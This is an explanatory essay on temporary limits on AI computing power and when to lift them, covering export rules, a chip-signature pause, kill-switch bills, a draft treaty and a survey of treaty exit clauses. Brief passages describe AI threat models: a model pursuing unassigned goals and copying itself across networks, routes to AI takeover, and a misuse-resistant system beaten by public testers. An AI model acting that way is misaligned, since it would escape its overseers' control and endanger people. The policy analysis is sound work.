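# When to lift temporary limits on AI computing power: readiness tests, certifiers and the risk that the limits become permanent

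## Compute controls as a way to buy time

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. A compute control is any rule that limits who may hold those chips, how many they may hold, or how large a training run may be. Governments already use such rules to keep advanced chips from rival countries. Some researchers and technologists want to use them to hold back the most powerful AI while work on defences catches up, then lift them once the defences are good enough to do without them.

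"Compute" can mean the hardware or the amount of work the hardware does. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues illustrate the second meaning by comparing the compute that goes into a model to the distance a car travels, and the performance of the chips to the car's speed. The amount of compute is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications, and chip performance is measured in FLOP per second. A cluster of chips running at 10²⁰ FLOP per second would need 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

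Regulators care about a model's total compute because it roughly tracks what the model can do. The compute behind the top models grew about 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, according to Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Compute is still a loose guide to danger. Because better algorithms can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, Pistillo and colleagues recommend treating a compute threshold as a filter that prompts a closer look at a model.

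### Why compute can be controlled at all

Algorithms, data and trained models are information, which is hard to take back once shared. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts chips with the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. A chip is a physical object that its holder can unplug, and two people cannot use the same processing time. Officials can also count chips and look up their specifications, which nobody can do with talent or ideas.

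Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. According to figures in Sastry and colleagues, a cluster of 20,000 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip often used as a standard unit) draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and storage.

Very few firms can make the chips. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that in July 2026 the Dutch company ASML made all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC of Taiwan did about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) made all the high-bandwidth memory. A government or treaty body that could monitor those companies would see nearly every new frontier chip, although *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concedes that China has an emerging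 supply chain of its own. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing time rented abroad.

How long this will hold is less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split enforcement into three jobs: policing the facilities that inspectors already know about, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to stay workable and the third to fail. Satellites reliably spot facilities above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that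 own them, but has located the buildings for only 15% of them (it was looking only for large sites). As algorithms improve, a dangerous training run needs fewer chips and fits into a more ordinary building. Compute controls therefore weaken over time even if nobody repeals them, which is one reason to treat them as a way to buy time.

### The kinds of control, and which are in force

Export rules decide which countries and companies may buy advanced chips or the machines that make them. They are the main compute controls in force in December 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that exports of ASML's chipmaking machines are already restricted. The US has both loosened and tightened its chip rules this year. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved some sales to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review (*Revision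 to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In November it tightened other rules, with the stated aim of stopping companies from getting round the limits by renting chips in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026; "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI).

The November rule took effect on the 19th. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide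 licensing scheme that the government had already said it would not enforce.

A proposed addition, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where exported chips are. In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill. The industry's trade association says the tracking may be infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The committee version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

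Caps on training runs, which remain proposals, would forbid anyone to train a model with more than a set number of FLOP. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), suggests a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. Clusters above a certain speed would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Such a cap differs from the compute thresholds in some laws. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, only required developers who crossed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to report to the government.

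Limits on data centres restrict what a single site may hold or whom it may serve. The strictest are in treaty proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which every AI chip sits in a monitored facility with inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, and the operator can cut power to the whole building from one point. No such regime exists. The November export rule contains a much narrower limit, based on how much processing power a data centre, or a linked group of them, supplies to the listed companies.

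The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, is the main American example of a standby power, which restricts nothing until someone uses it. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports that the bill covers models that cost $100 million or more to train, and that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill had not become law by late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).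 The shutdown power would apply to particular AI systems and would not affect the world's stock of chips.

The US chip rules now in force exist to keep compute from a rival. None of them is meant to buy time for better defences, and when they end does not depend on whether anyone's defences have improved.

### Buterin's pause

In *d/acc*, an essay published on 5 January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a standby power to pause AI work through control of the chips themselves. The title is his shorthand for speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power widely. Critics from the AI safety community had told him that this would be a fine plan with fifty years to spare, but that human-level AI might be three years off and superintelligence another three, so someone also had to slow the dangerous work. Buterin found this the most compelling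 objection to his views, and the pause is part of his answer. He would start with legal liability for the people who use, deploy and build AI, and would turn to hardware only if he became convinced that liability was too weak.

What he then wants is the ability to cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99% for one or two years "at a critical period". One way to do it is to register hardware and verify its location. The more advanced version works like this:

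- Manufacturers build a trusted component into every industrial-scale AI chip they produce. Consumer hardware does not get one.
- Once a week the component needs three fresh signatures, from major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
- With all three, the chip runs for another week. If any signature is missing, it stops.

The signatures are the same for every device, so the signers cannot keep one customer's chips running while stopping everyone else's. With an even 90% cut in computing power, a 100-day computation would take 1,000 days. With a 99% cut, it would take about 27 years.

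Buterin supports the scheme mainly because he thinks warning signs may come before a catastrophe, and humanity would then want to take the transition more slowly. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Until then, the scheme would burden developers little. He also expects it to stay effective longer than rules based on training cost. He points out that DeepSeek's v3 model reached state-of-the-art quality for about $6 million, far below the $100 million threshold in a recent California bill. By contrast, he notes, the quality of AI has depended on available compute through several generations of the technology.

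His other reasons are political. Governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety laws, and he considers militaries the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI. An all-or-nothing signal makes such exemptions hard to arrange. The nuisance of going online every week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to laptops. The scheme would also bind all countries equally, whereas export controls rest on trusting only one's own side.

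The design covers chips that factories have yet to make, so the power to stop chips would be weak until new hardware had replaced much of the existing stock. (Aguirre thinks firmware updates could bring some of his own, similar requirements to existing chips.) The signing rule also makes a pause easier to start than to end, because any one of the three bodies can stop the chips by withholding its signature, but restarting them takes all three. Because the signal is the same everywhere, the signers cannot restore compute in stages, such as a tenth of it first and then more if nothing goes wrong.

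Buterin gives a duration for the pause but no test of readiness. He does not say what the three bodies should look for before they sign again, or what happens if the defences are still poor after two years or good enough after eight months. He admits that the pause has gaps and calls both it and liability "temporary stopgaps". As a rule of thumb, he says a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. If that is about right, a control on industrial chips cannot hold back a given capability for much longer than five years, and something else has to be in place by then.

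### The defences that the time is for

A pause would give time to build defensive technology, which makes harm harder to do or less damaging when it happens. Buterin asks how an AI would take over the world and matches a defence to each route: hacking our computers, creating a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other. Aguirre would let an international agency raise the compute limit once it judged this safe, perhaps when developers can offer provable guarantees about their systems. That is a standard for the AI itself, not one of Buterin's defences. Alignment, computer security and biodefence are the three defences that matter most for deciding when a pause could end.

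Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend, such as stopping when told to, even halfway through a task. Once compute is plentiful, many more organisations will be able to train powerful systems and run them in large numbers, and alignment is supposed to prevent those systems from acting against the people running them. Sastry and colleagues describe a failure in which a model pursues goals nobody gave it and copies itself from network to network like a computer worm. Alignment methods protect only where developers use them, and a model that follows every instruction will help criminals unless its developers have also trained it to refuse.

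Computer security has to cover those gaps. Web browsers, for example, already run each site's code in a sandbox, a sealed compartment that keeps a malicious page from reaching the user's files. With plentiful compute, criminals and hostile states could run skilled AI attackers around the clock, and hardened software is supposed to keep them out of power grids, banks and hospitals. It should also keep them out of AI companies, because a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

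Biodefence is meant to protect against diseases that someone designs with an AI's help. Cleaning indoor air is the clearest example, because a good filter removes a virus even if no one has seen it before. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 that filtered air has already slowed. Pocket devices detect the virus, and about 60% of people put on a mask or stay at home when warned, which is enough to make the outbreak shrink. These filters and detectors have to be in ordinary buildings before the outbreak starts, so success in a laboratory would be weak evidence that a country was ready.

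The three will mature at different times, and somebody has to judge when they are good enough. Proposals have focused on switching AI off, and even that is unsettled. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would pull a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Lifting the limits raises the same difficulties. If they are lifted too early, powerful AI arrives while the defences are still weak. If they stay too long, people go without the medicines and growth the technology would have brought, and whoever controls the limits keeps a power that was meant to be temporary. It is still unclear what someone would have to show, and to whom, before the limits are lifted.

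## What an exit criterion is, and the forms it can take

An exit criterion is a condition, stated in advance, for loosening or ending a control. If a government caps the size of training runs and states the condition for lifting the cap, developers know what to work towards, and outsiders can object if the government lifts the cap before the condition is met or keeps it afterwards. If the government states no condition, the cap ends when enough powerful people want it gone, and their reasons may have little to do with the defences.

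Treaty lawyers call such a clause a resolutory condition. The UN's International Law Commission observed in its 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* that most modern treaties fix their duration, specify an event that will end them, or give members a right to leave. One of its examples is the Convention on the Political Rights of Women, which ends if withdrawals leave it with fewer than six members.

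### Withdrawal, review and repeal

A treaty can include a right to withdraw but no exit criterion. Withdrawal releases one country and leaves the others bound. Withdrawal clauses are widespread, as Helfer notes in *Exiting Treaties* (2005), and a country may use one for reasons unrelated to whether the treaty has achieved its purpose. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a country could leave on twelve months' notice. During that time it would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, so leaving would not free it to train bigger models.

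A periodic review requires someone to examine a control, but not to change it. In British law, a review provision may include a duty to consider whether a rule's objectives are still appropriate and whether there is another way to achieve them (*Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes*, 2013). The Institute's draft combines a review conference every three years with unlimited duration, so delegates could meet for decades without changing the cap.

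Governments repeal a cap when they change their minds, and they need no special clause to do so. As the International Law Commission points out, the members of a treaty can end it whenever they all agree, whatever its terms. A cap with no exit criterion is therefore not legally permanent, but nobody can hold governments to a standard for ending it, because they never set one.

### Loosening or ending, "only if" or "when"

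Meeting a relaxation condition loosens a control by one step, for example by raising a cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Meeting a termination condition ends the control altogether, including inspections. The difference matters most when the decision turns out to be a mistake. After a relaxation, the inspectors and chip records are still in place, so governments can lower the cap again fairly quickly. Germany, France and the United Kingdom activated a "snapback" mechanism of this kind in August 2025 to bring back UN sanctions on Iran (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2026). After a termination, governments would have to rebuild the system before they could restore the cap.

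Drafters also have to choose between necessary and sufficient conditions. A necessary condition must be met before the cap may end, while a sufficient one ends the cap once it is met. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a necessary condition, under which AI developers who had paused work after a dangerous test result would resume only if they reached certain safety thresholds. If a law contains only necessary conditions, officials can keep the cap even after all of them are met. If it has a single sufficient condition that covers only alignment, the cap could end while hospitals and power grids were still easy to hack. A cap meant to wait for alignment, computer security and biodefence needs a list of conditions that are sufficient together, and a duty to lift the cap once all of them are met.

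### Six clauses for one cap

Suppose a treaty bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the Institute's draft. Its exit clause could take at least six forms. Several appear in Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML about when an AI treaty should relax its limits. The sample clauses here are invented.

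**A fixed date**

> The cap ends on 31 December 2031.

A sunset clause is a provision under which a rule expires on a set date unless someone renews it. The UK Parliament's glossary entry *Sunset clause* says legislators include one when they want a chance to decide on a law's merits again after a fixed period. For example, the US Patriot Act of October 2001 had a sunset clause set for the end of 2005 (Prospect, *Coronavirus and parliament*).

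Under a sunset clause, the cap ends on a set date if nobody acts, so deadlock cannot prolong it. But the date is a guess about when the defences will be ready. Companies could stockpile chips and prepare their biggest training runs to start as soon as the cap ends. Enforcement might also weaken before then. In a British committee debate from the 2007–08 session (*New Clause 2*, TheyWorkForYou), a speaker warned that regulators might stop issuing sanctions as a sunset approached, because their power to do so was about to end.

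**A measured condition**

> The cap ends when a model trained under it has withstood 10,000 hours of attack by paid testers without giving usable help on any of ten listed weapons tasks.

Developers could train the model on those ten tasks, or hire weak testers. A pass can mislead even when nobody cheats. Finke describes a 2025 trial of a system built to resist misuse. Over 3,000 hours, no tester drew harmful output from it on all ten test cases, though they succeeded on many. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people beat all ten within five days. If the pass mark had been "no tester beats all ten", the cap would have been lifted a few days before the public challenge showed that it should have stayed in place.

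The same clause can also lead to deadlock, because a government that wants to keep the cap can insist on a pass mark that no system will ever reach. The wording "usable help on any" may already set such a mark.

**An expert finding**

> The cap ends when twelve members of a fifteen-member scientific panel find that developers can train larger models without a serious risk of losing control of them. The United States appoints five members, China appoints five, and the other parties together appoint the remaining five.

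A panel can weigh evidence that the drafters never thought of, but governments can pack it with scientists whose views they already know. Four dissenters can block a finding here, so either the United States or China could keep the cap in place through its own appointees. If eight votes were enough, any two of the three groups could overrule the third. The panel must also make a political decision about what counts as a "serious risk". Scientists can estimate the chance of a disaster, but they aren't trained to decide how large a chance the public should accept.

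**A vote**

> The cap ends when three-quarters of the parties vote to end it.

Ending the limits by a vote is close to repeal, except that the drafters have fixed the majority in advance. The voters need no evidence, and a rich country could offer poorer ones chips or money for their support. Requiring unanimity prevents that but gives every party a veto. Changing the Institute's draft treaty would take consensus on its Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. Its drafters see this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the limits. It would also let either country keep the limits long after the danger had passed.

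**The absence of incidents**

> The cap ends after three consecutive years in which no AI system has caused ten deaths or $1 billion of damage.

Finke points out that anyone who wants the cap to stay can stage an incident. People who want it lifted can also hide incidents or blame them on the user. It is often unclear whether the AI system, its owner or its manufacturer is at fault, and many incidents involve people who meant harm. Finke reports 370 incidents from one tracker for 2025, of which malicious actors caused 211. Even an accurate count would be weak evidence, because three years with few incidents involving models below the cap would show little about models a hundred times larger.

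**A decision to write the criterion later**

> A technical commission will propose conditions for ending the cap within five years. If the parties have not adopted them by then, the cap lapses.

If the last word were "stays" instead of "lapses", the incentives would reverse. Whichever side likes the default can reject every proposal and wait.

The Antarctic mining ban has the opposite default. Under the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), the ban continues unless a binding legal regime is in force that includes an agreed way to decide whether mining would be acceptable, and on what terms. The drafters left later negotiators to set the criterion for allowing mining. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* notes that the ban has no time limit.

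### A treaty that mixes the forms

The *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean* (2018), in force since June 2021, keeps commercial fleets out of waters that melting ice has begun to open. The countries that joined, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed to this because they do not know enough about the fish there to manage a fishery. Governments that held back larger AI models until someone understood them better would be in a similar position.

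The ban runs for 16 years, to 2037, and then renews for five years at a time unless any party objects. Scientists from the member countries run a joint research programme, and at least every two years the governments consider whether the stocks could support sustainable fishing. If the governments decide that the stocks could, they may begin negotiations to set up a body to manage it. The fisheries agreement also provides for small, closely monitored exploratory fishing, which yields evidence that waiting alone would not produce.

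Decisions of substance require consensus, so they can still deadlock. Until 2037, one country can block the opening of a fishery that the science supports. From 2037, any country can end the ban by objecting to its extension, even if there is no scientific case for fishing.

### Finke's survey

Finke looked for precedents in nine main treaties. Six concern weapons: the START nuclear treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. The other three are environmental: the Paris Agreement on climate change, and the Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

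None of the nine treaties specifies an achievement or a finding that would end the whole treaty. START was to last 15 years, with an optional five-year extension. The Washington treaty had a minimum term of about 14 years, after which any member could end it on two years' notice, and Japan did. The ABM Treaty had no end date, but either side could leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States left in 2002. North Korea used a similar clause in 2003 to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though many members do not recognise its withdrawal.

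Nine treaties are a small sample, and weapons treaties are an odd place to look for exit criteria because their members mostly want the limits to last. The Arctic fisheries agreement, which is not among the nine, is closer in spirit to a bridge, a control meant to last only until the defences are ready. But it also lacks a full exit criterion, since a finding that fishing would be sustainable only allows negotiations to begin. So Finke's main observation, that a government drafting an exit clause for AI would have little to copy, holds up.

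### The grades

Finke judges each type of condition by four qualities. Accuracy is how closely the condition tracks whether AI development has become safe. Verifiability is how easily the parties can check that the condition holds. Preservation of sovereignty is how much control each state keeps over its own obligations, and precedent concerns the record of earlier treaties.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
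|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Criterion written later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

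"Progress in preparedness" covers several possible tests. One would require mathematical guarantees about what a system can output. Another would require researchers to explain a model's outputs through a complete list of the concepts it computes with. A third might require governments to submit plans for handling mass job losses. Finke recommends none of these in particular and considers none sufficient by itself.

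Some of the grades seem inconsistent with Finke's own arguments. Finke grades the absence of incidents medium for accuracy, but calls it weak evidence and doubts that it shows anything about development without the limits. Finke also grades it high for verifiability, despite the difficulty of assigning blame and the risk of staged incidents. Low for accuracy and medium for verifiability would fit better. The global project, a single internationally monitored effort to build advanced AI, gets a medium for accuracy even though it would still have to work out when its own limits should end. Finke also describes the project as a necessary condition in the Institute's draft, but the draft lists it only as something that the conditions "may include".

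The "high" grade for preparedness is also generous because nobody can know how accurate a test is until someone writes it. That is presumably why the last row has no grades for accuracy or verifiability, and the same reasoning applies to preparedness. The public challenge that defeated the misuse defences in five days is a warning of how far a plausible test can fall short.

In the oddest comparison, Finke grades a cap with no exit condition medium for accuracy and a cap with a fixed end date low. If AI development ever becomes safe, a cap with no exit condition is certain to be wrong eventually. It can look more accurate than a date only if keeping a cap too long is a much smaller error than lifting it too early. Many people worried about AI believe that, and they may be right, but it is a judgement about how bad each error is, and a single grade for accuracy hides it. Separate grades for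 the two errors would have shown which conditions tend to lift a cap too early and which tend to keep it too long.

The overall ranking depends heavily on the weights. If a high counts as three points, a medium as two and a low as one, the fixed date ranks first with nine, and preparedness ties with two others on eight. If accuracy counts double, preparedness leads with eleven and the fixed date has ten. Finke does not add up scores this way, and such small margins would be a weak reason to prefer one criterion over another.

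### Accuracy against verifiability

No row in the table is rated high for both accuracy and verifiability. Anyone can check a date, and the parties can at least count incidents. But they need to know what would happen if developers trained much larger models, which they cannot observe while the cap is in force and must infer from smaller models. The more closely a condition addresses that question, the more it relies on somebody's judgement, which a rival government has good reason to distrust.

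This tendency is strong, but drafters can weaken it. If the parties raise the cap one step at a time, they can study models at 10²⁵ FLOP before they decide about 10²⁶, much as exploratory fishing produces data about fish stocks. Each decision then requires less extrapolation from the evidence. This works only if the danger grows gradually and shows up in tests before it does harm.

Finke also considers restricting dangerous abilities directly, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without human help. Such a ban might never need an exit criterion, because it would not affect safe models of any size. It would still require a reliable test for each ability. Finke admits that nobody has a specification that would withstand deliberate evasion, and prefers compute limits because they are easier to verify.

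### Five years, then a decision

Finke recommends a mixture. The agreement would initially last five years. A new organisation, set up during that time, would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits and later judge whether they had been met. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any country could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

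Finke's example is an agreement between the NATO countries and China. It assumes that the US and China have already agreed to limit their AI companies, which is probably the hardest step. It also leaves out Russia, India, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and so the firms that make most of the world's advanced chips and memory. Finke includes the withdrawal clause mainly because a country outside the agreement might have a realistic chance of building frontier AI, and would drop the clause if no such country existed.

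The withdrawal clause matters more with these members than in a treaty among equals. Legally, a country that withdraws releases only itself. But if either China or the United States left, the other would have little reason to keep the cap, so either could end the agreement in practice. Four months is roughly the time a cluster running at 10²⁰ FLOP per second would need for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP (116 days). A country that had prepared in secret could announce its departure and finish a very large model within eight months, without breaking the cap while still bound by it.

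The case for writing the conditions later is that people will know more by then. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to research on the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. Finke would reverse the order, setting the limits first and the conditions for relaxing them afterwards, because AI moves much faster than ozone loss. Experts could watch how safety research progresses under the cap and then write better tests.

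But the governments will also know more about who stands to gain. At the start, neither side can be sure which of them a particular test will favour. Five years later, their own scientists will be able to tell them, and each will bargain for the test its companies can pass first. Finke wants all the parties to approve the conditions, so that they are neither too lax nor too strict, and suggests letting a smaller group decide if unanimous approval looks unlikely, as it does with more than thirty governments involved. A country that wants the cap to end doesn't need to compromise, because it can refuse both the conditions and the extension.

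If the parties never agree, the only exit criterion left is the date, five or seven years after the start. That is the form Finke grades lowest for accuracy, along with extraordinary events. The cap would also have weakened by then. According to the Institute's draft, the operations needed to reach a given level of ability have fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in year five would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today, and in year seven about 2.2 × 10²⁷. (The draft would restrict research on algorithms partly for this reason.)

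Deferral therefore postpones the problem, but it gives a named organisation a deadline and a list of dangers to cover, which is more than an open-ended promise to review the limits. It would be more useful if the parties agreed at the outset on a fallback test, even a crude one, to apply if the negotiations failed, so that each government knew what it was risking by holding out.

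## What current bills and proposals say about ending the limits

Finke proposes that governments limit AI first and settle how to end the limits within five years. Most of the best-known proposals of 2025 and 2026 include a condition for ending the limits from the outset, but few include a way to test whether it has been met. A useful comparison of the proposals covers what ends each limit, whether anyone could measure that, who decides, and what happens if nobody acts.

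### Waiting for scientists to agree

The draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in writing before they start. Sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could finish a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week. MIRI wants the limits to last until AI development is "no longer catastrophically dangerous", which it thinks could take decades.

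In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they suggest what might show that this point has come:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving alignment problems for years
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution

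World leaders could add other conditions, for example about unemployment or the concentration of power. But the list comes from the commentary, where the drafters leave the details open to debate. Neither the treaty's article on duration nor its article on amendments contains a condition for ending the treaty. However, a country that attacks a data centre to prevent someone from building superintelligence would have to state publicly the conditions under which it will stop attacking.

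The suggested conditions would be hard to apply because someone would have to decide how many years of success are enough and which problems count. Researchers would also build their record on models below the cap, while MIRI expects much harder alignment problems to appear only in more capable systems, where humanity could not recover from a failure. The draft treaty's technical body could authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, which might produce better evidence, but the draft includes this as an exemption for safe activities and does not connect it with lifting the cap.

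Either the United States or China could block a higher cap. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. If nobody acts, the caps therefore stay where they are, even if the experts come to think they are too loose.

Some of this vagueness is deliberate. MIRI's researchers do not know how hard alignment will be, so they want a treaty that allows for a long halt even if leaders later decide that a shorter one will do. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They also foresee that the treaty could end for a reason unrelated to readiness. If leaders came to fear that someone was building superintelligence in secret, they would have to weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves.

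MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty includes steps for adopting the limits gradually. The US and China would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange information about their most capable systems, and only later negotiate caps. The *Summary* has no similar steps for lifting the limits, although governments that need several steps to build enough trust for a cap would probably need several more before they trusted each other enough to remove it.

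The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 also relies on scientific consensus, but requires public support as well. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until a "broad scientific consensus" held that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the idea had "strong public buy-in". Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the statement in the findings of his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

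Sanders also quoted a March 2023 open letter whose signatories asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It is easy to check whether six months have passed. Surveys could measure agreement among scientists and approval among the public, but someone would first have to decide whom to survey and what share counts as "broad" agreement or "strong" approval. If 80% of machine-learning researchers and 40% of computer-security researchers thought superintelligence would be safe, supporters and opponents of lifting the limits could each cite a survey.

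Even so, the two conditions have an advantage over a purely technical test or an expert panel, because they let the people who would bear the risk decide whether to accept it. But public support can change for reasons unrelated to safety, such as an expensive advertising campaign or the prospect of a cure for cancer.

Both conditions are necessary for lifting the ban, but the signatories did not commit to lifting it once scientists and the public agree. The statement also creates no institution to determine whether they agree. If a government adopted the wording as it stands, the ban would stay until someone with the power to end it chose to do so.

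### Congress as author and judge

Sanders introduced his data-centre bill, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States. A site would count as an AI data centre if a company develops or runs AI models there at scale, or if it exceeds 20 megawatts and has high-powered server racks or liquid cooling. The bill would limit the growth of American compute, but existing data centres could keep operating and their owners could train models of any size in them.

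Building could resume only after Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews AI products before release and approves only those that are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
- workers benefit from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth with the public
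- new data centres do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
- local communities can approve or reject each data centre
- new data centres receive no government subsidies and create union jobs with strong labour standards

One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

Some items on the list are easy to check, such as whether a data centre receives a subsidy. Others may be impossible to satisfy. A data centre that runs on anything but perfectly clean electricity contributes a little to climate change, and no known policy prevents all job losses from a new technology. But the difficulty of measuring these outcomes hardly matters, because the bill only requires Congress to pass laws that ensure them. The limits could end before workers were secure or AI products were safe, and the bill assigns nobody other than Congress to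 judge whether the laws ensure these outcomes.

Congress would therefore set the conditions for ending the moratorium, be responsible for meeting them, and decide whether they had been met. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later majority could end the moratorium with a single sentence and ignore the other conditions on the list. The requirement for an express ending means little more than that the moratorium lasts until Congress repeals it, as any law does. The list would still add political pressure, because members who voted to resume building without the promised protections would have to do so openly, and their opponents could point to each item they had dropped.

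The bill also would not lift any part of the moratorium if only some of its conditions were met. A company that met every condition for data centres could not build one while Congress was still debating how to share the wealth from AI. If Congress passed all the protections but left out the sentence ending the moratorium, the moratorium would continue. Ending it would take a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. A president who wanted to keep the moratorium could therefore do so with the support of just over a third of the Senate.

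In the meantime, Congress would get little evidence about the dangers of AI to help it judge whether it was safe to resume building. The Secretary of Energy would have to publish a quarterly report on every AI data centre, covering eleven subjects, including water use, greenhouse gases, noise, wages and land deals. None of the eleven concerns what the AI models inside can do or whether people are better protected against them.

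A separate part of the bill comes closer to a real exit criterion. The Commerce Department would have to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. The ban would stop applying to a country once it had such laws, without another vote in Congress, though people could easily disagree about which laws are "comparable". Ending the moratorium at home would not end the export ban. The ban would also start before the United States had passed any such laws itself, so American companies would at first be unable to supply AI data centres almost anywhere.

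This part of the bill answers a common worry about pauses. According to the bill's findings, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Both men were describing conditions for starting a pause, but their support could also disappear if a single rival resumed.

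### Waiting for a regulator

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that goes further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, describes a ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI, but gives no condition for lifting the ban. Six months earlier, Sanders had approvingly quoted a call for a ban that governments might one day lift.

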